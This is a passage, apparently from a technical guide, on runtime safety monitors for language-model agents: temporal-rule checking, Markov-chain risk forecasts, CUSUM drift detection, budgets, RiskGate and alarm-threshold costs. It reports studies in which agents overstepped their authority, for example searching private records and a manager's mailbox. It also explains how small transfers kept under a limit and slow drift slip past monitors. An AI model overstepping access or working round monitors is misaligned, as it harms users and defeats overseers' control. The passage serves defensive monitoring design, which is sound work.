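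The condition about labels matters in practice because the language models made errors. They labelled 98% or 99% of the facts correctly in a game about science experiments and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in a game about delivering packages by truck. Even at 98% accuracy, the chance of getting 100 labels right in a row would be 13% if the errors were independent. One version of TRAC therefore resets the rule after each violation, so that a wrong label does not cause the rest of the run to count as a violation.

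### Language models as judges of long runs

A simpler design gives a language model the rules and the record of the run, and asks it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with such judges in the three games. Some judges received only the rules, others also received examples of compliant and forbidden behaviour, and a third group received correct labels for every step. They scored each method over 40 runs with F1, a measure that falls when a monitor misses violations or reports false ones.

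TRAC scored highest overall, and with a small labelling model it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to have been following patterns over time rather than recognising individual events.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The researchers determined the right answers by running TRAC's logic on perfect labels, so TRAC could err only through bad labelling. The judges worked from rules in English, so any ambiguity in the wording would count against them. In a separate test, though, neither more precise wording nor adding the formula reliably improved the judges' accuracy.

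The researchers also built artificial records in which labelling was trivial. Each step described a random observation, such as a red oval beside a deer, and the judge had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Half of the records satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The distance between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps.

Smaller models became less accurate once the events were about 10 steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models remained accurate on this rule at every distance, but on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, their accuracy fell with distance too. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step mentioned more objects. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may handle longer gaps and harder rules. TRAC avoids this source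 of error because its rewriting works the same way after 1,000 steps as after one.

### Estimating the risk over the next three steps

TRAC uses the agent's own model to generate several possible continuations of the run. It checks each continuation against the rule and uses the share that break it as the estimated risk of a violation. If four of ten continuations break the knife rule, the estimate is 40%. The monitor intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold.

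Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead. An agent that has just taken the knife has four steps in which to use it, so no three-step continuation can violate the rule and the estimated risk is zero. The estimate can rise only after the next step, when three remain. That is early enough for chopping a carrot, but looking three steps ahead would be useless for the subscription account, where a mistake can take six days to produce a shortfall.

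The model also generates these continuations without any replies from the environment, so it might plan to chop a carrot that is not in the fridge. For a payment agent, the method would not predict a price rise or a declined card unless the agent's own text mentioned one. The estimate mostly reflects what the agent intends to do next, which is useful if the danger comes from its intentions.

The researchers tested three interventions, with 40 runs for each setting:

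- **Choosing among alternatives.** The agent's model produces five possible outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Adding a reminder.** The monitor puts the part of the rule that the agent has yet to satisfy into the prompt and tells the model to check that it complies.
- **Switching models.** A copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules chooses the next action.

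For every combination of agent and game, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations without significantly reducing the agent's progress on its task. Picking the best of the three after seeing the results overstates the benefit a designer could expect from choosing one in advance. The researchers also selected models that were capable but still broke rules fairly often. A stronger agent might leave less room for improvement.

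### Learning the odds from past runs

TRAC must run the agent's model many times before each prediction. ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei developed with two colleagues, does most of its computation beforehand, using records of past runs to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For the robot that leaves the stove on, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the permitted time. These three facts give at most eight states. ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moved from one state to another in the records. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. ProbGuard can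 also add one imaginary observation for every physically possible move, so that a rare move doesn't get a probability of zero just because it is missing from the records.

From these probabilities, ProbGuard calculates the chance *S*(*i*) that a run now in state *i* will stay safe:

*S*(*i*) = sum over *j* of *P*(*i* → *j*) × *S*(*j*)

*S* is zero in the unsafe state and one in states from which the run can no longer become unsafe. Suppose that at each step a robot cooking in the kitchen has an 80% chance of continuing, a 15% chance of finishing and turning the stove off, and a 5% chance of leaving with the stove on. A robot that is away has a 60% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. Then

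*S*(kitchen) = 0.80 *S*(kitchen) + 0.05 *S*(away) + 0.15

*S*(away) = 0.60 *S*(kitchen) + 0.30 *S*(away)

In the solution, the probability of staying safe is about 95% in the kitchen and 82% away from it. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. With a threshold of 90%, it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. With a threshold of 70%, it does nothing until the time limit has passed, because the probability never falls below 82% before then.

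ProbGuard can calculate these probabilities in advance and look them up during the run. Each check of a household agent then takes less than 50 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action. In the experiments, ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a risk alert to its prompt. The alert contained the rule, the current state and the transition that made the prediction unfavourable.

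### Warning times and false alarms in driving

The researchers tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator with Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars. They used seven scenarios in which the car eventually broke a traffic law or crashed. The table shows how many seconds before the violation ProbGuard gave its warning, and how often it flagged safe runs, which came from six other situations, such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

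| Rule that the car broke | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
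| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard warned before every violation at every threshold. But at a threshold of 0.7 it also flagged every safe run, so an alarm at that setting gave no information about whether the car was in danger. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came from this setting. At 0.5, three quarters of the safe runs still triggered an alarm.

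Only the threshold of 0.3 avoided false alarms, and at that threshold three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A car moving at ten metres per second that brakes at eight metres per second squared takes 1.25 seconds to stop, so a warning 0.34 seconds before a collision would be too late for braking alone. Another warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, but the check itself takes about 0.1 seconds in this simulator. It is fair to count these cases as successful predictions if the aim is only to foresee the violation, but a monitor that has to prevent it needs to warn while the car can still stop.

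Changing the threshold has an effect only if it crosses one of the probabilities that the chain assigns to its states. This may be why some warning times were identical at all three settings and another jumped from 0.01 to 15.15 seconds. A designer who needs a warning time between these two has to add more detail to the states, because changing the threshold can't produce one.

### Household agents

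The researchers also tested ProbGuard on an agent that controlled a simulated household robot and was built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Without a monitor, 40.63% of the runs became unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. These shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the unsafe and completed runs do not appear to overlap. We can therefore calculate how many unsafe runs each monitor setting prevented and how many completed tasks it lost, which the last two columns give as shares of the unmonitored figures.

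| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt at 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt at 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt at 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt at 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Halting at 0.9, the strictest setting, prevented 94% of unsafe runs but also eliminated 82% of completed tasks. A monitor that halted runs at random would reduce both by the same share, so this setting was only slightly better than chance. The forecasts distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones better at 0.7, but the monitor still eliminated two thirds of completed tasks.

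Re-prompting at 0.9 struck a much better balance with the same forecasts. A robot can often finish the job after an unnecessary alert, but not after the monitor halts it. However, the agent can ignore the alert, and about a third of the unsafe outcomes remained. For a fire hazard, a designer might prefer a response that turns the stove off directly.

### What thirty runs can establish

ProbGuard has a *probably approximately correct* guarantee. With enough recorded runs, its estimated probability of staying safe falls within a chosen margin of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. The researchers chose a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, which for the driving model requires between 185 and 1,016 runs, depending on the scenario. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario to test whether the monitor is useful with little data.

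The lower figure matches a standard bound on the number of runs needed to estimate a proportion:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = ln(40)/0.02 ≈ 185

With 30 runs, the same bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.25. If the estimate is 0.5, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which includes both the lowest and highest thresholds in the driving test, 0.3 and 0.7. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

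The driving guarantee also covers only the specific probability that ProbGuard checks, because the researchers had to leave out the imaginary observations. Apollo's car stays in the same state from one moment to the next with a probability above 99.9%, and moves between some states less than once in 100,000 steps. Tiny errors in estimating these rare moves produce huge errors in the long-run forecast, so the stronger guarantee would need an impractical amount of data. Without the imaginary observations, any move missing from the records gets a probability of zero, even though an event that happened in none of 30 independent runs could still have a true rate of almost 10%. For the household agent, whose tasks progress more steadily, the stronger guarantee needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

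More data would not correct a bad choice of facts. In the chain for the stove, a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, because the third fact changes only when the time limit passes. Both robots therefore get the same forecast, but if each is two minutes from the kitchen, only the first can return in time. This violates the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. A designer could add a fact such as "away for more than five minutes", and ProbGuard's traffic rules do include a countdown to the deadline. But each new fact can double the number of states, and the chain then needs more runs to cover them.

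Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors of this kind. Experts supply the facts, and describing the states took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car. If an expert never thought of gas leaks, the chain would assign them no risk, however many runs the researchers recorded.

The driving results are also weak evidence about language-model agents. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control rules and contains no language model. The researchers included it to show that ProbGuard can monitor any agent whose states it can observe. A car encounters similar situations many times, but an agent with a command line may encounter one that no earlier run contained. The agent's behavior can also change with a new model or prompt, and ProbGuard does not update its chain during a run.

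### Asking a language model to foresee the consequences

A language model can make the forecast without a list of facts or a Markov chain. *SafePred* (2026) gives the model the proposed action and a written safety policy, and has it predict what is likely to follow. This could work in unfamiliar situations, because the model can draw on general knowledge. But an analysis of the system's failures found that the quality of the forecasts depends on the model's reasoning and the policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that forecasting before every action can also take a lot of computation.

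*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four recent language models on office-style digital tasks and household tasks. In one condition, the agent could ask for a forecast and decide what to do with it. In another, the monitor checked each action and blocked those with a bad forecast until the agent revised them.

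On the digital tasks, the optional forecasts lowered the safety score of two of the four models. Blocking raised the score of all four by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but used more than six times as many tokens as working without forecasts. In the household tasks, blocking increased the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for only one model.

An experiment with false forecasts suggests that some of the safety gain had little to do with predicting violations. With one model, ordinary blocking gave a safety score of 85.1 and a completion score of 82.4. When the researchers replaced the forecasts' content with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. A high safety score therefore does not show that the monitor detected danger, because an agent that can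 hardly act breaks few rules.

Zhao and colleagues also checked forecasts against recorded runs. Several models predicted the immediate action fairly well but missed far more of the risks in later actions, while their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

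Finally, the researchers had the monitor run each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and observe the result instead of forecasting it. This removes most of the guesswork about the next step. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, because agents still broke rules later in runs whose earlier actions had passed this check.

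## Detecting a slow approach made of small steps

A check on single actions passes all five of the $4,800 transfers in Marín and Chaudhary's structuring example, because each is below the bank's $5,000 threshold for a second approval.

The remedy depends on why the agent keeps making transfers. It may be working as usual and have five invoices to pay, so that only their sum is dangerous. Keeping a running total deals with this. Or the agent's behaviour may have drifted, perhaps because a new model version or a changed prompt has made it favour large payments, and a statistical test can detect the change. The agent, or an outsider who can influence it, may also have learned the limit and be staying just below it. Limits that can tighten but not loosen during a run make such adaptation harder.

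### Running totals and budgets

A running total like the one in AgentCore's transfer rule might allow at most $10,000 to any one account in 30 days, so the monitor would allow two $4,800 transfers and block the third. This keeps losses to any one recipient within the designer's limit without determining why the agent is making the transfers.

The same method works for customer records read, messages sent to outsiders, or files deleted. An agent that exports 1,000 records one at a time uses as much of the budget as one that exports them in a single call.

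The designer has to decide when the budget refills. If it refills on the first of each month, an agent can send $9,600 on 31 January and another $9,600 the next day. A sliding 30-day window prevents this, but still allows about $120,000 over a year. That may be fine for rent, but for irreversible losses, such as leaked secrets, the budget should not refill during the run.

The monitor should limit the total across all accounts as well as the amount per account, or the agent could spread the money over many accounts. It should deduct each amount when it approves the call, not when the payment completes. Any helper agents must draw on the same budget.

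The unspent part of a budget is a margin, so a designer can apply the barrier condition to it and slow the agent down as the money runs out. But budgets work poorly for actions that are normal when they are occasional. Suppose 5% of an agent's transfers are usually close to the limit. A cap of 50 such transfers would stop an agent that is behaving normally after about 1,000 transfers in total, while an agent that starts making half of its transfers close to the limit could make about 100 in total before reaching the cap. For these actions, the monitor needs to detect a change in how often they occur.

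### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It scores each observation by how much better a suspected new behaviour explains it than normal behaviour does, and adds up the scores. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, contrast this with a test on the latest observation alone. That test has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, but it discards earlier observations, a loss that matters most when the change is small.

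If *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of observation *x* under normal behaviour and *p*₁(*x*) is its probability under the new behaviour, the score is the *log-likelihood ratio*

ℓ(*x*) = ln(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

The monitor updates its total *W* after each observation:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)), starting from *W*₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a chosen level.

For the bank transfers, the monitor can record whether each amount is near the limit, say between $4,500 and $5,000. Suppose the normal share of these is 5% and the designer wants to detect a rise to 50%. A near-limit transfer then scores ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, and any other transfer scores ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64. With an alarm level of 9.21, a run might go like this:

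| Transfer | Near the limit? | Score | Total |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | No | −0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 3 | No | −0.64 | 1.66 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.30 | 3.96 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.30 | 6.27 |
| 6 | No | −0.64 | 5.62 |
| 7 | Yes | 2.30 | 7.93 |
| 8 | Yes | 2.30 | 10.23 (alarm) |

Four near-limit transfers in a row are also enough, so this monitor would raise an alarm on the fourth $4,800 transfer.

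The reset at zero prevents earlier good behaviour from offsetting later bad behaviour. Normal transfers score about −0.49 on average, so without the reset, 1,000 of them would take the total to about −495. After a jump to 50%, the agent could then make about 600 more transfers before the total returned to zero.

### Why slower drift takes longer to detect

After the change, the average score per observation is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new behaviour differs from the old:

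*D* = sum over *x* of *p*₁(*x*) ln(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

The total therefore climbs by about *D* per step. Setting the alarm level at ln(*N*) keeps false alarms at least *N* steps apart on average, which gives an approximate detection delay of

delay ≈ ln(*N*)/*D*

For one false alarm per 10,000 transfers, the level is ln(10,000) = 9.21. The table shows the delay for different increases from the normal 5%, with the scores tuned to each increase. The last column counts the near-limit transfers beyond those expected at the normal rate.

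| New share near the limit | Divergence | Transfers before alarm | Extra near-limit transfers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.830 | 11 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.324 | 28 | 7 |
| 15% | 0.070 | 131 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 446 | 22 |

A slower drift takes longer to detect and can do more harm before the alarm. At $4,800 each, the extra transfers total about $24,000 after a jump to 50% but more than $100,000 after a rise to 10%. Change detection therefore can't replace a budget, which limits the loss however slowly the agent drifts.

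A better test would not remove this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that no detection rule with a given false-alarm rate has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden therefore judged rules by their average delay in the worst case, and proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. Later work showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal by this criterion.

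These results assume that the behaviour changes abruptly and that the designer knows what it will change to. If the near-limit share rises from 5% to 6%, the divergence is only about 0.001, so the early part of a gradual drift adds almost nothing to the total.

A wrong guess about the new behaviour can do more damage. Suppose the monitor uses the scores for a jump to 50%, but the share of near-limit transfers rises only to 15%. The average score is then 0.15 × 2.30 − 0.85 × 0.64, or about −0.20, and it stays negative for any share below about 22%. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm sounds only if several near-limit transfers happen to come close together. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work noting that the delay can exceed the usual time between false alarms. This could happen if the agent switched to transfers of $4,000, because it would produce fewer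 near-limit transfers than a healthy agent.

A designer can run several CUSUM tests at once, each tuned to a different change, and act on the first alarm. With four tests, adding ln(4), or about 1.4, to each alarm level keeps the guarantee of at least 10,000 steps between false alarms. The delay in detecting a rise to 15% then increases from 131 transfers to about 151, a modest increase given that the tests also cover the other changes.

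### A change is not always a danger

CUSUM's standard formula also treats observations as independent, whereas an agent's actions come in related groups. At the end of the month, an agent might pay twenty large invoices in an hour, which would trigger an alarm even if this happens every month. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in what normally happens given the preceding events. Here, the monitor would compare the payments with those at earlier month-ends. Tests based on betting can relax some of the other assumptions.

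The same paper lists ordinary reasons a deployed language model's behaviour may shift, including new users, different prompts and updated documents, none of which is harmful in itself. A CUSUM alarm means that the agent is acting differently, and the monitor needs separate information about the state to judge whether the change matters. For example, if the account holds $50,000 and the user has just hired three contractors, the user may want more large transfers.

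When nobody can write down the probabilities, a neural network can learn the scores from examples. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses this approach to detect when a language model starts making things up. The learned CUSUM detected the change within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler per-token test at the same false-alarm rate. These figures cover only the cases that the method caught, and they concern text rather than an agent's actions.

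### Limits that only tighten

The statistics above assume that the agent does not respond to the monitor. An agent or outsider that adapts can use refusals to find a limit, and can exploit any rule that relaxes the limit after good behaviour. For example, if the monitor raises the transfer limit after every 50 transfers that raise no alert, someone planning a large theft can make ordinary transfers until the limit is high enough.

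A simple defence is to let limits tighten during a run but never loosen. The monitor should also keep a fixed baseline of normal behaviour for the whole run. If it keeps updating the baseline from the agent's recent actions, then after a rise from 5% to 6%, it treats 6% as normal, and the next rise to 7% again looks small.

The drawback of this defence is that every false alarm can leave a permanent restriction. If each one cuts the current limit by 10%, ten of them leave the agent with about 35% of its original allowance. Someone outside the run has to review and restore the limits, or a well-behaved agent will eventually be unable to do its job.

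Tightening the limits also does not stop an opponent from using whatever allowance remains. An opponent who stays below every limit from the start never triggers any tightening, so the total loss still depends on the budget.

### RiskGate

Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate combines drift detection, a forecast and limits that only tighten. It calculates three margins, each of which is 1 when there is no deviation, zero at the limit and negative beyond it:

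- The drift margin compares the agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with their usual frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- The fairness margin compares how often the monitor blocks requests from one group of customers with how often it blocks everyone else's. The limit is a difference of 25 percentage points.
- The stability margin shows whether the part of RiskGate that selects its thresholds has become erratic.

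RiskGate sets any margin below −1 to −1 and combines the three into a *Viability Index*:

*VI* = 0.5 × drift + 0.3 × fairness + 0.2 × stability

RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index to predict when it will reach zero. If the index is 0.6 and falls by 0.01 per operation, the forecast is 60 operations.

The Autopilot, which controls the thresholds, responds if the index falls below 0.3, if the predicted time is too short or if any margin is zero or negative. It may tighten the thresholds, leave them unchanged or stop the agent, but not loosen them. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted move, but they count a stopped agent as viable, so the proof doesn't show that the agent can keep working safely.

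The ban on loosening thresholds protects the margins from manipulation. The drift margin is the threshold minus the measured divergence, divided by the threshold. If the threshold is 0.085 and the divergence is 0.080, the margin is 0.06. Raising the threshold to 0.160 would lift the margin to 0.50 without any change in the agent's behaviour.

RiskGate can still loosen its limits gradually, because a learning algorithm selects drift thresholds from feedback on past decisions. Marín and Chaudhary describe their design as erring towards overestimating risk, but the algorithm penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss, which pushes it towards looser thresholds. A designer who wants limits that only tighten during a run would have to switch this learning off until the run ends.

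### A healthy index with a broken limit

An average can hide a violation. If the margins are 0.9 for drift, −0.3 for fairness and 0.8 for stability, the index is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52

This is well above the Autopilot's trigger of 0.3, although the agent has already broken the fairness limit. If the other two margins are 1, even the worst possible fairness margin leaves the index at 0.4, so a fairness violation alone cannot set off the trigger. RiskGate still catches the violation because it also checks each margin separately. The smallest margin is more useful than the index for deciding when to intervene.

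The forecast has the same problem. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of an agent that handles loan applications, in which the monitor blocks a minority group's applications more and more often. At application 300, the fairness margin is 0.376 and the index is 0.760. Without intervention, the fairness limit would be broken at about application 481, but the straight-line forecast has the index reaching zero at about application 1,519, more than 1,000 applications too late.

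The index cannot reach zero before at least one limit has broken, so this estimate is never earlier than the real event, which makes it dangerous as a warning. The paper calls it conservative for the same reason, but a cautious estimate would err by underestimating the time left. In the example, the Autopilot intervenes at application 300 because of a separate target for the difference between the groups. As an improvement, the paper suggests fitting a line to the fairness margin alone, which would have given the right answer here.

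A separate forecast for each margin can also be late if the decline accelerates. The subscription account from the earlier example starts with $6,000 and a daily outflow of $500, which the agent raises by $100 every day. On the first three mornings, the balance is $6,000, $5,500 and $4,900. A straight line through these values predicts that the balance will reach $2,000 a little over five days after the third morning, but it falls below $2,000 within four. RiskGate can warn that a curve fits the recent values better than a line, but the warning does not correct the forecast.

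In the transfer example, the index starts at 0.913 and barely moves during the first four payments. Their effect on the drift measure is 0.00184 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085, because transfers were already a fifth of the agent's activity and the measure doesn't include amounts or destinations. A separate pattern rule blocks the fifth transfer. It applies to three or more transfers to one account that are each below $5,000 but total at least $5,000. The third transfer already meets these conditions, but in the worked example the rule blocks nothing until $19,200 has left. A budget of $10,000 per account would have stopped the third transfer without an index or a forecast.

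The numbers in these examples are assumed, not measured, so there is no evidence yet that RiskGate's more complicated parts work better than a few budgets and pattern rules.

### How much do real agents drift?

Marín and Chaudhary argue that without adaptive control, an agent whose behaviour has begun to shift will cross a limit within hundreds of operations. One of their two sources is Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), a simulation of 847 workflows in which detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. Because the workflows were simulated, these figures are not a sound basis for predicting when a real agent will go wrong. The other source is a set of eleven failures that researchers documented while attacking live agents for two weeks, which is evidence that failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

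There is better evidence that real language models exceed their authority during a task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks in mock environments and recorded 25,207 runs. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email had the contact details it needed, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to take the shortcut.

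The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed 27% of the tasks, so its low rate may reflect how little it did. For 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

The rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents. Their automated check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. When a person audited 20 of the finished tasks, the permitted path was feasible in only 70%, so some of the violations may have been hard to avoid.

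Agents tended to collect too much data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and they most often went beyond the requested task or continued for too long at 60% to 80%. A limit on data access therefore has to apply from the start, while a check on whether the task is finished matters more towards the end. A single forbidden call was enough for a run to count as overstepping, so a CUSUM test that needs 11 actions could easily be too late. A permission rule could block many of these calls immediately if someone had specified what the task required.

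Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM more directly, on 2,823 runs by language-model agents. The monitor learned from healthy runs to predict measurable features of the next step, such as the wording of the output and the tool used. It then added up unusually large prediction errors. The monitor detected 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections of runs that included them.

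Adding up evidence helped most when more steps remained after the fault. In Dubey's tests on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the monitor with CUSUM detected 9 percentage points more failures than one without memory when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. In a separate collection built by other researchers, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and the monitor caught only 5% of failures at its chosen threshold.

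The baseline also has to come from the monitored agent. Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and then used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. A model update could therefore make an old baseline useless.

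None of the monitors that looked for surprising steps could detect a slow change of goal. CUSUM adds up small prediction errors, but when an agent's goal shifts gradually, each step may follow so naturally from the last that the error stays normal. A measure of the run's consistency with itself detected some of these changes, but only weakly. The agents in these experiments used small models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the detection rates may not carry over to stronger models. But the difficulty would remain for any monitor that predicts each step only from recent ones. A designer can address this by comparing the agent's current work with the user's original request.

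## Setting the threshold: false alarms against missed harm

A monitor that estimates risk needs a threshold for acting, whether it uses a classifier's score, a CUSUM total or a forecast from past runs. A lower threshold stops more harmful runs but also more harmless ones. ProbGuard, for example, gave the most advance warning only at a setting that also flagged every safe drive. A designer can choose between settings by comparing the harm an intervention would cause with the harm it would prevent.

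### When an intervention is worth its cost

Suppose that harm will follow with probability *p* if the monitor does nothing, and that it would cost *L*. An intervention costs *C*, needed or not, and averts a share *e* of the loss. The expected cost is *pL* without the intervention and *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* with it. Intervening is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that might delete customer data, causing a $10,000 loss. Having a person check the command costs $5 and averts 80% of the loss. The check is worthwhile if the probability of deletion is above 5/(0.8 × 10,000), which is 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. At that probability, 1,600 checks cost $8,000 and save an average of $8,000, so a monitor can be worth having even if almost all its alarms are false.

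The threshold rises with the cost of the response. If the monitor's only option is to halt an overnight job at a cost of $500, it should wait until the probability of harm exceeds 6.25%.

The rule needs a true probability, and a monitor's score is often a poor substitute. Even after Vasudev and colleagues corrected their failure predictor for overconfidence, its predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, more than 200 times the 0.0625% threshold. When the threshold is this low, a designer has to calculate the probability of harm from the monitor's measured error rates and the frequency of harmful actions.

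### Waiting for more evidence

The formula compares acting now with never acting. But a monitor can often wait one more step, which gives it more evidence but may let it prevent less of the loss. Suppose the next step would show for certain whether the run is harmful. Intervening now averts a share *e*₀ of the loss, and intervening after the next step averts a share *e*₁.

Acting now has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*₀)*L*. Waiting costs *p*(*C* + (1 − *e*₁)*L*), because the monitor then pays for an intervention only if the run is harmful. Acting now is cheaper when

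*p* > *C*/(*C* + (*e*₀ − *e*₁)*L*)

The table uses the same $5 and $10,000, with 80% of the loss preventable now.

| Share of the loss still preventable after the next step | Act now if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | Never; waiting is free |
| 79% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 0.50% |
| 40% | 0.12% |
| 0% | 0.0625% |

In the last row, the current step is the last chance to act, so the original rule applies. Real evidence is rarely conclusive, which makes waiting less valuable and lowers the other thresholds toward 0.0625%.

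In the subscription account, waiting does no harm as long as maximum cuts would still work the next day. A monitor that can measure the distance to the boundary should therefore require strong evidence before intervening when the boundary is far away, and very little when it is one step away.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Five dollars may cover a quick check, but if the agent abandons its task after an intervention, *C* includes the value of the whole task. Adjusting the threshold does not always reduce this loss. Vasudev and colleagues tested one model with six thresholds between 40% and 90%. The model answered 57% of the research questions correctly without a monitor and between 43% and 54% with one. When they intervened at random steps about as often as the predictor did, it answered 49% correctly. Each setting covered only 100 questions, so the differences between thresholds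 may be due to chance, but most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from interrupting the model at all, rather than from when it was interrupted.

Users may also switch off a monitor that bothers them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If each false alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a user turn off a monitor that would have prevented $5,000 of future losses, that risk adds $5 to the alarm's average cost. This doubles *C* and therefore the threshold.

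Some harms are too large for a probability threshold to be useful. If *L* is a billion dollars, the threshold is 1 in 160 million, and no test could show that an action's risk is below that. The formula also treats a loss that bankrupts a company as equal to many small losses with the same total. For such harms, a designer does better to ban the action or keep the agent inside a calculated kernel than to tune the threshold.

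### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. Its classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second examines the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

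| | False alarms on ordinary calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

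If one call in 10,000 is harmful and the rates for overeager actions apply, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms over 10,000 calls, which saves $4,050 at $5 each. It also lets through an extra 0.104 harmful actions on average. If each causes a $10,000 loss and a block would have prevented 80% of it, the extra misses cost $832. Under the cost rule, the second stage is therefore the better choice unless the loss per harmful action exceeds about $49,000.

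The cost of a false alarm in auto mode depends on how many others there are in the session. A single one usually costs less than $5, because the agent only has to find another way to proceed, and this seems to favour using the first stage alone. But auto mode hands control to a person after 20 blocks in a session, and at a false-alarm rate of 8.5% the agent would reach this limit after about 235 calls.

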